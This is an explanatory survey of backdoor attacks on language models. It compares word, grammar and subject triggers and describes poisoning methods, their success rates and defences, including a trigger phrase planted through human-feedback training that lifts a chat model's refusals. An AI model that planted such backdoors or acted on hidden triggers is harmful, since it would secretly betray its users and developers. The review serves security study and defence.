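# Backdoor attacks on language models: word and structure triggers compared with meaning-based triggers

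## What a backdoor is and how triggers differ

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition an attacker chose in advance. Researchers call the condition the trigger and the behaviour the payload, which might be a wrong label, a slanted answer or a harmful command. On other inputs, a backdoored model answers questions, writes code or classifies film reviews about as well as a model without a backdoor. Ordinary testing rarely exposes the backdoor because testers have no reason to try inputs that meet the condition.

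Backdoors became prominent in image recognition. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes road-sign detectors that mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when the signs had a small sticker on them. On signs without the sticker, the detectors' average accuracy was within three percentage points of that of a detector trained without the backdoor.

Gu and colleagues defined a trigger broadly, as any "secret, attacker-chosen property" of the input. That definition covers both a sticker and the topic of a paragraph. Most work on text has used much narrower triggers: a rare word, a fixed phrase or an unusual sentence pattern.

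### Where an attacker gets in

Developers build a language model in stages, and most rely at some point on material from strangers. In pretraining, the model learns from text scraped from many sources, so an attacker who controls some of those sources can change the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, explains that when publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and change what the pages contain. Researchers can study a harmless pretraining backdoor in Gaperon-8B, a model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase nine tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced how that switch works inside the network.

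The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers or human judgements of the model's replies. Developers may deliberately gather this material from many people, as NIST points out, and an attacker can be one of them.

Many organisations don't train a model from scratch but download its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and adapt them. Whoever uploaded the weights controlled the training and could have altered the procedure as well as the data. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this model poisoning, as distinct from data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies only data and the victim does the training. Gu and colleagues had already covered downloaded models in their sticker experiments. They retrained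 part of a backdoored detector for US signs on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The resulting model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the sticker.

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, also count as backdoor attacks those that plant instructions in a finished model's prompt. These leave the weights unchanged and have more in common with other kinds of prompt manipulation.

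What an attacker can do depends largely on their access, so researchers state a threat model, which sets out their assumptions about the attacker's abilities, knowledge and goals. Someone who slips examples into another party's dataset has to keep the altered share small, or the people curating the data may notice, but a malicious model builder doesn't have this constraint. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* that most earlier experiments kept the altered share to 5% or lower because they assumed an outsider, and that a builder could poison a large part of the data or even all of it. A defence that works against an outsider may therefore fail against a builder.

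### How poisoning plants the rule

Start with a clean set C of training pairs, each a text and its correct answer. The attacker picks some texts, the set P, applies a trigger function T to each and attaches a chosen target answer t. The model then trains on

D = C ∪ { (T(x), t) : x ∈ P }

that is, on the clean data joined with the altered pairs. Nothing else about training needs to change. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors over the whole of D. Errors on C push the model towards normal behaviour, errors on the altered pairs push it towards t, and the model can reduce both only by telling triggered inputs from the rest. Gu and colleagues added their altered images to the dataset and left the originals in place. For those images the mark was the only thing separating a picture with the right label from the same picture with the wrong one, so the mark was the obvious cue to learn.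 They could see the result inside the road-sign network: three groups of artificial neurons fired when the sticker was present and stayed quiet otherwise. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor in just these terms, as an implanted rule.

In the clean-label variant of the attack, every altered example keeps an answer that a human checker would accept. The attacker adds the trigger only to texts that already deserve the target answer, and the model still learns to associate the two. NIST notes that this usually takes more poisoned examples but is more realistic when the attacker cannot change labels. When the model writes text instead of choosing a label, the target t may be a whole reply, and a researcher may score the payload by degree, for instance by how insulting the reply is.

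A subject trigger requires no change to the input. An attacker who wants slanted answers to every question about one company can collect questions that are already about the company and change only the answers. T(x) is then simply x, and the trigger condition depends entirely on how the attacker chose P. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger. When the trigger is an inserted word, researchers can delete it and compare the two versions. Subject triggers don't allow this useful control, because removing the company from a question about it produces a different question.

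### Measuring an attack

Four numbers recur throughout the literature. The counts below are invented, but they are similar in scale to those in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019), an early study that made an older type of neural network classify negative film reviews as positive.

| Measure | What it counts | Worked count |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | Training examples that the attacker altered or added, as a share of all training data | 100 of 10,000 reviews: 1% |
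| Attack success rate | Triggered inputs that produce the payload | 285 of 300 negative reviews with the trigger come out positive: 95% |
| Clean accuracy | Inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly | 930 of 1,000 untouched reviews: 93% |
| False trigger rate | Inputs without the true trigger that set off the backdoor anyway | 60 of 300 negative reviews containing only part of the trigger come out positive: 20% |

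An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a low poisoning rate. The attacker also wants clean accuracy to match an unpoisoned model's, so that a buyer's tests don't reveal the backdoor.

Researchers calculate the poisoning rate in different ways. Fendley and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the size of the whole training set, while *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) divides it by the number of clean examples in the original set. The difference is negligible at 1%, but if an attacker adds 5,000 examples to 10,000 clean ones, the first method gives 33% and the second gives 50%. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class, which is 5% of the whole set when there are two equal classes. Researchers also disagree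 on what rate is normal. Das and colleagues describe a 5% ceiling, while *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) gives the usual range as 1% to 20%.

Attack success rate needs a baseline because models without a backdoor also make mistakes. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, propose subtracting the rate at which a clean model gives the target answer on the same triggered inputs. They found that for attacks using style or grammar, the trigger was not the main reason for the very high published rates. Raw success rates are therefore more suspect for attacks that rewrite sentences than for attacks that insert words.

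*Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the false trigger rate, which measures how often parts of a trigger set off the backdoor. In one test, the trigger for a film review classifier was a sentence about having watched the film with friends at a nearby cinema the weekend before. The full sentence made the model label 96% of negative reviews positive, compared with 6% for a clean model. A fragment about watching the film with friends worked 94% of the time, one about watching it last weekend 93%, and one about watching it at a nearby cinema 40%. The false trigger rate is the average of the three, 76%, and people often write such things in genuine reviews. The backdoored model still had 93.4% accuracy on clean reviews, so measuring clean accuracy did not reveal the problem.

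### Two questions to ask of any trigger

Most triggers can be sorted by two questions. The first is whether a simple test of the text's form, such as a string search, a grammar parser or a word count, can detect the trigger without taking the text's meaning into account. The second is whether the trigger is rare in ordinary text.

An attacker could alter a sentence in a film review in several ways. One example is the sentence "The jokes fall flat because the plot is thin."

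- With an inserted nonsense word: "The jokes fall zorv flat because the plot is thin."
- In a less common grammatical form: "Because the plot is thin, the jokes fall flat."
- About a chosen subject, say shipwrecks: "The lifeboat scenes fall flat because the plot is thin."

A string search can find the nonsense word, which hardly ever appears by accident. A parser can identify the reordered sentence by checking whether it opens with a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* uses this pattern as its example of a rare structure. The pattern may be infrequent in a collection of reviews, but readers would not find the sentence odd.

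The form test fails on the shipwreck sentence. Another review might complain that nobody aboard the doomed liner has any reason to be there. That review has the same subject as the lifeboat sentence but shares no distinctive words with it. A list of nautical words would catch many such reviews, but it would miss some and wrongly flag a review that calls a comedy a sinking ship.

A trigger's form doesn't determine how rare it is. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, uses the meaningless string "tq" as a trigger in one experiment and the everyday words "completely" and "entirely" in others. A simple text search would find any of them, but only "tq" looks out of place. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) uses grammatical errors, which ordinary writers make every day, to trigger a backdoor in a document-search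 model.

| Trigger | Can a simple test on form decide it? | Rare in ordinary text? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word | Yes | Yes |
| Everyday word | Yes | No |
| Sentence opening with a subordinate clause | Yes, with a parser | Less common, but ordinary |
| Grammatical errors | Mostly, with a grammar checker | No |
| Several ordinary keywords together | Yes | Depends on how many |
| Much-discussed subject | No | No |
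| Obscure subject | No | Yes |

Only a tester who knows what to look for can answer the question about form, and a defender usually does not. Rarity matters because a defender who does not know the trigger can still notice unusual text. Filters that measure perplexity, meaning how unexpected a text is to a language model, depend on this rarity. Such a filter would miss the word "completely", although it is as much a surface pattern as "tq".

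Some triggers are hard to classify as word-based or meaning-based. Texts about a politician nearly always contain the politician's name, so a string search would find most of them even if the attacker chose them by subject. Fendley and colleagues distinguish poisoning every text that contains a specific name from poisoning every text that discusses political issues. Only the second requires a judgement about content. A few triggers are not properties of a single text. *You Are the Trigger* mentions small strings scattered across a conversation and a backdoor that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model.

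### A clash of words

The field uses its terms inconsistently, especially "syntactic". *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* uses it to refer to grammatical structure, as linguists do. Das and colleagues use "syntactically-triggered" for attacks that depend on specific tokens, so their comparison of syntactic and semantic triggers is between particular words and topics, and does not involve grammar.

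The term "semantic" is also used inconsistently. Das and colleagues use it to refer to the subject of the input. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) applies it to triggers made of one to five ordinary technical terms, which fire when all the terms occur anywhere in a query, so a string search can detect them without interpreting meaning. The reordered-sentence attack HiddenKiller has several labels. One work calls it syntactic, Fendley and colleagues call it "semantic", and Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning*, classify it under implicit triggers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, group grammatical and topical triggers together as "triggerless", although both have a trigger.

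The 2017 BadNets work was about images, but text researchers now use the name "BadNets" for inserting a rare token, and Zhou and colleagues credit the 2017 work with rare-word triggers.

From here on, a lexical trigger is a particular character, word or phrase. A structural trigger is a feature of the input's form, such as its grammar, style, length or place in a conversation. Both are surface triggers. A meaning-based trigger depends on what the input is about, whatever words express it. The keyword combinations in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* count as lexical because they depend on particular words.

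### The assumption under examination

Much of the research assumes that malicious activation can be identified from surface patterns. Researchers seldom defend this assumption, which tends to be implicit in their choice of test attacks. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) observes that early attacks on large language models commonly relied on a unique or rare pattern that the attacker deliberately inserted. Das and colleagues find that most studies since have kept to specific tokens, even as interest in triggers based on subject matter grows. Work on defences still relies on surface triggers too. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) tests its method against a rare token, a fixed phrase and a rare sentence structure. All three are surface triggers, so the results don't show how well the method would work against a trigger based on subject matter.

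NIST warns that methods which reconstruct a trigger or inspect a model "generally assume fixed backdoor patterns", and expects them to work less well against semantic triggers. Chen and colleagues also criticise some defences for working only when the type of trigger is fixed or known.

Few works explain why they use inserted strings as triggers, but such strings are convenient because a researcher can add one to any text and compare the triggered version with the original. They may also suit attackers. Yang and colleagues note that benign users are unlikely to type a rare word by accident, so the backdoor stays inactive until someone triggers it deliberately.

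A defender also has to make assumptions about the attack. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that without such assumptions, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The surface assumption is one option. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assumed that the backdoor creates the strongest feature in the training data, which could be a subject as well as a string.

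## The view that a trigger is a fixed word or phrase

Inserted strings are convenient for researchers, and they also help attackers, whose main difficulty is making a model respond only to the trigger. If a string appears unchanged in every poisoned example, a model can learn it from just a few. If the string is also rare, later training on ordinary text mostly leaves the learned response intact. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes the trigger as "often a rare feature in natural language text" and says the earliest poisoning attacks used fixed rare words.

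### How few examples a fixed string needs

In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Jiazhu Dai and Chuanshuai Chen used a whole sentence as the trigger. Their attacker can add examples to the training data but knows nothing about the model. They tested the attack on an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Starting with 10,000 film reviews, half of them negative, they inserted a remark about having watched the film into between 50 and 500 of the negative reviews and relabelled those reviews positive. They placed the remark at random points, sometimes in the middle of another sentence, to teach the model to respond to it anywhere. The attacker can then put the remark wherever it reads naturally.

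| Length of the trigger sentence | Attack success rate with 50 poisoned reviews | With 100 | With 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 57.5% | 82.0% | 96.8% |
| 10 words | 72.6% | 90.3% | 98.2% |
| 15 words | 78.4% | 95.5% | 98.3% |

Longer triggers worked better when there were few poisoned reviews. With 300 poisoned reviews, all three trigger lengths succeeded about 99% of the time. Accuracy on untouched reviews stayed within about one percentage point of a clean model's 84.5%. Yang and colleagues later measured a drawback of using an everyday sentence as the trigger, which is that parts of the sentence can also set off the backdoor.

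In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) compared triggers of three sizes: an altered character, a word and a sentence. They tested the triggers on film and product reviews, using LSTMs and BERT, a pretrained model that many text classifiers of the time were built on. For each size they made a crude trigger and one or more subtler ones that change the text's meaning less. The crude word trigger is one fixed word that appears in every poisoned review. One subtler attack replaces a word in the review with a rare synonym, so the trigger word changes from text to text. Another picks a word whose embedding, the list of numbers with which a model represents it, lies between those of a hidden trigger word and a word that fits the context naturally.

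The crude triggers were easier to learn. On a set of one-sentence film reviews, they reached 100% success with 2% of the training data poisoned. Three of the subtler triggers needed 3%, 4% and 6% to pass 90%. When Chen, Salem and colleagues removed the hidden trigger word from the blend and chose the replacement from context alone, success on a set of longer film reviews fell to 50.3%. They attribute the advantage of fixed words and sentences to repetition, which helps the model connect the trigger with the label. However, many of their high success rates come from a setting that makes the attack easier. In the main experiments they added a poisoned copy of every training text, so half the data was poisoned.

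Repetition also makes a trigger easier to notice. Ten crowd workers compared 700 poisoned texts with the originals and scored how well each kept the original meaning. The subtler character triggers scored 82% higher than the crude ones, and the subtler word and sentence triggers scored more than twice as high.

Chen, Salem and colleagues found a similar trade-off with trigger frequency. A common trigger word is hard to spot, but clean texts contain it too, and the model then misclassifies some of them. They saw the same effect when they used a verb tense as the trigger. The future perfect continuous ("will have been losing") worked almost every time on film reviews. The present perfect appears in 44% of the longer reviews, and using it as the trigger on that set lowered both success and accuracy by about ten points. In the one-sentence set, only 5.3% of reviews contain it, and success dropped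 by half a point.

The approach also worked outside classification. In an English-to-German translation model, three of the four subtler triggers added an extra German sentence to the output more than 90% of the time, with at most 1% of the training pairs poisoned.

### Why the word should be rare

A trigger word's frequency matters even more when someone else will train the model further. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied an attacker who publishes a pretrained model for others to download and fine-tune. The attacker never alters the fine-tuned model and does not know the victim's training settings. Kurita and colleagues argue that a common word such as "the" makes a bad trigger because it would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts and expose the attack. The word also appears in the victim's own data, so fine-tuning would probably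 overwrite its link to the payload. They therefore assume that the attacker picks a rare word.

Even a rare trigger word does not guarantee that the backdoor survives fine-tuning, which changes weights that the backdoor relies on. Let θ be the weights that the attacker releases and FT(θ) the weights after the victim fine-tunes them. L_FT is the victim's loss, which measures error on the victim's task. L_P is the poisoning loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen label to inputs with the trigger. The attacker wants to minimize L_P(FT(θ)) but must choose θ before the fine-tuning happens.

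Kurita and colleagues approximate the problem by looking at a single step of fine-tuning. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If the victim takes one step of size η, the poisoning loss changes by approximately

−η ∇L_P(θ)ᵀ ∇L_FT(θ)

The product of the two gradients is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. The whole expression is then negative, and the victim's training strengthens the backdoor. When the gradients oppose each other, the product is negative, the poisoning loss rises and the backdoor weakens. The attacker can discourage this by adding a penalty to the loss used to plant the backdoor:

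L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ)ᵀ ∇L_FT(θ))

The second term is zero when the gradients agree and grows as they conflict more, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Training on this combined loss steers the model towards weights where the victim's task and the backdoor do not conflict. The attacker needs to estimate L_FT, either from the victim's dataset if it is public or from a different dataset for a similar task.

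Kurita and colleagues add a step that relies on the trigger word being rare. Before planting the backdoor, the attacker can replace the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that already suggest the target label, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive reviews. The trigger then starts out strongly associated with that label, and the victim's fine-tuning barely changes its embedding because the word seldom appears in the fine-tuning data.

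They tested the full method on BERT with three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting toxic posts and detecting spam. The triggers were five meaningless two-letter strings. The attacker wanted the model to classify negative reviews as positive, toxic posts as harmless and spam as legitimate. They reported the attack success rate, which they called the "label-flip rate".

| Task | Flip rate, clean model | Flip rate, attacker has the victim's dataset | Flip rate, attacker has only a similar dataset |
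|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity | 7.3% | 100% | 96.7% to 100% |
| Spam | 0.4% | 57.8% | 60.5% |

When the attacker had the victim's dataset, performance on clean text fell by less than one point on all three tasks. The penalty mattered most when the attacker didn't have that dataset. With one substitute set of film reviews, ordinary poisoning flipped only 14.5% of negative reviews and lowered clean accuracy from 92.9% to 83.1%. With the penalty, the attack flipped 99.8% and kept accuracy at 92.7%. With two other substitute datasets, ordinary poisoning already flipped all the negative reviews, so the penalty's advantage depends on how well the attacker's data matches the victim's.

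Spam filters were harder to attack. Ordinary poisoning flipped 97% of spam but badly hurt the filter's performance on normal mail, which users would notice. When the attacker had the victim's dataset, the full method preserved the filter's performance but flipped fewer than six in ten spam messages. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam contains such strong signals, including repeated talk of drugs and quick money, that a few odd strings often can't outweigh them. The attack was also weaker when the victim fine-tuned with larger steps and smaller batches of data. The flip rate for sentiment then dropped to between 50% and 63%, and clean accuracy fell by one or two points.

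In a more realistic test, the triggers were the names of five technology companies: Airbnb, Salesforce, Atlassian, Splunk and Nvidia. The poisoned model classified every negative review containing the names as positive and still scored 92% on clean reviews. Kurita and colleagues conclude that a company or politician could use the method to make a sentiment classifier favour them. Company names come close to a trigger based on subject matter, but the researchers inserted them into film reviews, where they were just unusual words. The results do not show how the model would treat a complaint that describes a company without naming it.

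### Making the string harder to notice

A meaningless two-letter string in the middle of a sentence looks wrong to a reader. Later researchers kept the fixed trigger but tried to make it less conspicuous, or to make accidental activation less likely without using nonsense words.

In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) replaced letters with characters from other alphabets that look almost identical. For example, the Cyrillic "е" and the Latin "e" have different numbers in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. A reader sees an ordinary word, but the software that splits text into tokens does not recognise it and substitutes a placeholder for unknown text. The model then learns to connect the placeholder with the payload. The BadNL attack with invisible characters works in the same way.

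Li and colleagues first attacked a detector of toxic comments. With 3% of the training data poisoned, replacing one letter at the start of a comment made the detector pass 83.7% of toxic comments as harmless, and replacing three letters raised this to 98.7%. With only 87 comments poisoned, or 0.3% of the data, replacing three letters still worked 97.9% of the time. They also attacked a model that answers questions about a passage, and 27 poisoned examples among about 92,000 were enough for a success rate above 90%. In a translation model, success depended strongly on the position of the altered letters. The researchers trained the backdoor with the letters at the start of the sentence, and it worked 99.8% of the time with letters there, 35.6% with letters at random positions and 5.7% with letters at the end.

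Look-alike letters fool people, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a spelling checker could filter them out. The checker might also delete legitimate uses, such as mathematical symbols. Their second attack avoids this weakness because it does not use a fixed string. The attacker has a language model write a fluent continuation of each text, and the continuation serves as the trigger. To check that the backdoor did not depend on the subject, they trained it on continuations about topics such as law, religion and space, and tested it on continuations about the military and monsters. It still worked 97% of the time on toxic comments when the continuations were long enough. The backdoored model had apparently learned to recognise the style of the model that wrote the continuations, which is a structural trigger rather than a lexical one.

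A trigger can also require several ordinary words at once, a combination that users are unlikely to supply by accident. Prompts often have separate parts, such as an instruction ("detect the sentiment of the sentence") and the text it applies to. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put one trigger word, or key, in each part. In their setting, the attacker is a provider who trains the model and offers it to others.

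A model that sees only examples with both keys may learn to respond to either one alone. Huang and colleagues therefore add "negative" examples, which contain some of the keys but keep the correct answer. If each of n keys is tied to its own part of the prompt, there are 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations, or two for a pair of keys. In text, a key can also appear in the wrong part of the prompt, so they considered seven kinds of negative example for two keys.

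On a task of recognising emotions in short messages, the attack on LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, succeeded 100% of the time. The false trigger rate was below 2.06%, and accuracy on clean messages was slightly higher than an unpoisoned model's. Huang and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 3%, but this counts only the examples with both keys. By default, each kind of negative example is as numerous as the examples with both keys, so the attacker has to alter far more than 3% of the data, which is easier for a provider than for an outsider.

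Splitting the keys also made each part of the prompt look less odd. On the same task, adding one word raised perplexity by about 505 in the instruction and 572 in the message. Adding both words to the same part raised it by about 1,601 in the instruction and 1,294 in the message. Split keys would therefore be harder to detect with a filter that checks each part separately, though even one word raised perplexity substantially.

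*MetaBackdoor* (2026) combines a rare string with a minimum input length, so that the backdoor should fire only when both conditions hold. The model tended to rely on the string over the weaker length signal, and the researchers had to choose training examples with the length boundary in mind to make it learn both conditions. This supports the idea that a fixed string is an unusually easy cue for a model to learn.

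*EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different limitation, that one trigger word does not suit every user. If the trigger is "truck", Americans may type it often and set off the backdoor by accident, while British users write "lorry" and never activate it. Training a separate backdoor for each word takes time, and the model may forget earlier triggers as it learns new ones. The attacker, again a malicious provider, starts instead with an embedding that does not belong to any word. An embedding is a list of numbers, so the attacker can adjust it gradually until it reliably produces the payload, which is impossible with a word. The attacker then trains the model to respond to this "soft trigger" and changes the embeddings of chosen words to match it. Any of those words now activates the same backdoor, and adding another word does not require retraining the whole model.

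Yan and colleagues report success rates near 100% in tests of four language models and six languages. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists rare words, spelling variants and equivalents in other languages among the words that an attacker can link in this way. From the user's side, the trigger is still a list of words, because the attacker has to link each one deliberately. It may look like a trigger based on meaning when the words refer to the same thing, as "truck" and "lorry" do, but the method could link "truck" and "teapot" just as well.

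### Fixed phrases in large language models

Most of these attacks target fine-tuning or assume control of the whole model, but fixed phrases have also worked as triggers at other stages of training. Developers often train chat models on human feedback. People choose between possible replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write replies that the second model rates highly. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that an attacker could poison these choices so that, after training, a trigger phrase made the chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They called this a universal jailbreak backdoor, where a jailbreak is a way to bypass a model's safety training.

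Rando also co-wrote *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reports the largest experiment on poisoning pretraining data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage means more documents. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. They tested whether the percentage matters at all.

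They trained models from scratch with 600 million, two billion, seven billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. For each of these eight set-ups they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, and they ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

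Souly and colleagues gave each model the openings of 300 texts it had not trained on, once with the trigger at the end and once without, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish has high perplexity, so a large gap means the trigger works. They judged that a gap of more than 50 indicated noticeably degraded text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the gap exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also emerged at a similar point in training across the sizes. Larger models are trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If the pattern continues, poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because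 an attacker has more places to plant the same number of documents. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model tested was small compared with today's leading systems.

To test a different payload, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original pretraining. The trigger, a phrase of three Latin words, was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and runs with the same number of poisoned examples reached similar success rates whatever the share. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made them less efficient, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

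They also tried phrases similar to the trigger. Right after poisoning, some of these set off the backdoor. In a run where training then continued on clean data, the model soon stopped responding to almost all of them, while its response to the true trigger faded more slowly. In that run, at least, the backdoor became more specific to the exact phrase over time.

The pattern held in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at each of three dataset sizes from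 1,000 to 100,000. Under a formula they fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times larger would require only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. They caution that other formulas could fit about as well.

The study's main limit is its payload, gibberish, which is much less dangerous than leaking data or writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. Before safety training, a model will often continue a harmful text anyway, so nobody can tell at that stage whether a backdoor for harmful answers has worked. They do not know whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. Nor did they show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the full training that turns a model into a chat assistant; in their small simulation of such training, the backdoor almost disappeared. All their triggers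 were fixed strings, so the 250-document figure may not apply to triggers that depend on the subject of a text.

### Looking for the odd word out

If a trigger is a fixed word or phrase, defenders have something definite to look for, because the rarity that makes it useful to the attacker also makes it stand out.

Kurita and colleagues turned this into a test of the finished model. The defender inserts one word from the vocabulary into every text in a sample and records how often the label flips. After repeating this for every word, the defender plots each word's label-flip rate against its frequency in a large collection of books. Most rare words have little effect on the label, and a common word such as "great" may change some labels for good reason, so a very rare word that flips many labels is suspicious. In the sentiment and toxicity models, the five trigger strings were easy to tell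 apart from other rare words. They were less distinct in the spam model, where the attack was weaker.

Kurita and colleagues expected that triggers made of several words would defeat the test. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, too many to try one by one. The composite attack uses negative examples to train the model to ignore each key on its own, so a plot of single words would show little.

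Other defenders have searched the training data for triggers. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* looks at how words change the internal state of an LSTM to find the likely trigger word, then removes the examples that contain it. This requires no separate set of trusted data. Perplexity filters can also expose individual trigger words, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes. But real text contains many harmless oddities, and Souly and colleagues point out that such filters can raise false alarms.

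Chen, Salem and colleagues proposed detecting triggers by rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment, for example by replacing its adjectives, and checking whether the model's prediction changes. A clean review should get a different label after the rewrite, while a review whose trigger survives the rewrite should keep the same label. In preliminary tests, this method distinguished clean reviews well from those containing fixed trigger words or sentences, although some ways of rewriting worked poorly because they also deleted the trigger.

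In principle, this test could also work on triggers that are not words. For example, a review about shipwrecks is still about shipwrecks after its adjectives change, so a backdoor tied to that subject would also keep the label fixed. Chen, Salem and colleagues tried the test only on their crude triggers, which were altered characters, fixed words and fixed sentences.

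## The view that a trigger is the form of the text: grammar, style, length and turn

In 2021 Fanchao Qi of Tsinghua University and varying groups of colleagues published three attacks that add no trigger word or sentence to the text. They objected that the words or sentences inserted in earlier attacks disturb the grammar or flow of the text around them, so people and simple filters can detect them. Surrounding a trigger word with fluent generated text does not fully solve this, because the same word still appears in every poisoned example. The three attacks instead use a property of the whole input as the trigger, such as its grammar, style or pattern of word choices. Other researchers have since used the wording of the prompt, the order of languages, the number of turns in a conversation and the length of the input as triggers.

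### A rare sentence pattern

*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses grammar as the trigger. The attack relies on SCPN, an existing neural network that paraphrases a sentence to fit a given grammatical template. A template lists the main parts of a sentence in order without specifying the words. The template for "I like apples" is one of the simplest, a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.

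The attacker parses every sentence in the training data, counts how often each syntactic template occurs, and picks the rarest of the twenty templates that the paraphrasing model SCPN works with. For all three datasets in the study, the rarest template opens with a subordinate clause, as in "Because the plot is thin, the jokes fall flat." The attacker then paraphrases a random sample of training sentences with SCPN, discards paraphrases that repeat words or have very high perplexity, and attaches the target label to the rest. The victim model trains on these paraphrases and the remaining normal examples. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker paraphrases an input with the same template.

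Qi and colleagues tested the attack on one-sentence film reviews, offensive social media posts and news articles. They tried it on an LSTM, on BERT straight after poisoning, and on BERT after further training on clean data.

| Dataset | LSTM | BERT | BERT after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| Offensive posts | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| News articles | 98.5% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

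Inserted words and sentences reached 100% success on BERT straight after poisoning, so the grammatical trigger was only slightly less effective. Accuracy on clean text stayed within 2.4 points of an unpoisoned model's. Qi and colleagues poisoned a large share of the training data, 20% for the first two settings and 30% for the third, but they chose those rates to maximise success, not to find the smallest rate that would work. The 91.5% figure may also overstate how well the attack works. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) took a BERT model with the same kind of backdoor and fine-tuned it on clean film reviews, after which the trigger flipped only 41.7% of negative reviews.

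Rare sentence patterns make better triggers than common ones, for the same reason that rare words do. When Qi and colleagues attacked BERT using the most common template, which already appeared in 32% of the film reviews, the attack success rate was 88.9% and clean accuracy was 86.6%. With the rarest template, which appeared in 0.01% of reviews, the success rate was 96.9% and clean accuracy was 90.4%.

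Qi and colleagues also asked why the LSTM was harder to attack. They froze each poisoned model and trained a small classifier to tell SCPN's paraphrases from original sentences, using only what the model had computed. It was right 78.4% of the time with the LSTM and 96.6% with BERT. They suggest that more powerful models may be more vulnerable because they pick up more features of the text, but two kinds of model are limited evidence for that. The test also can't show whether the classifier detected grammar or some other pattern in SCPN's output, since SCPN had produced every sentence with the trigger.

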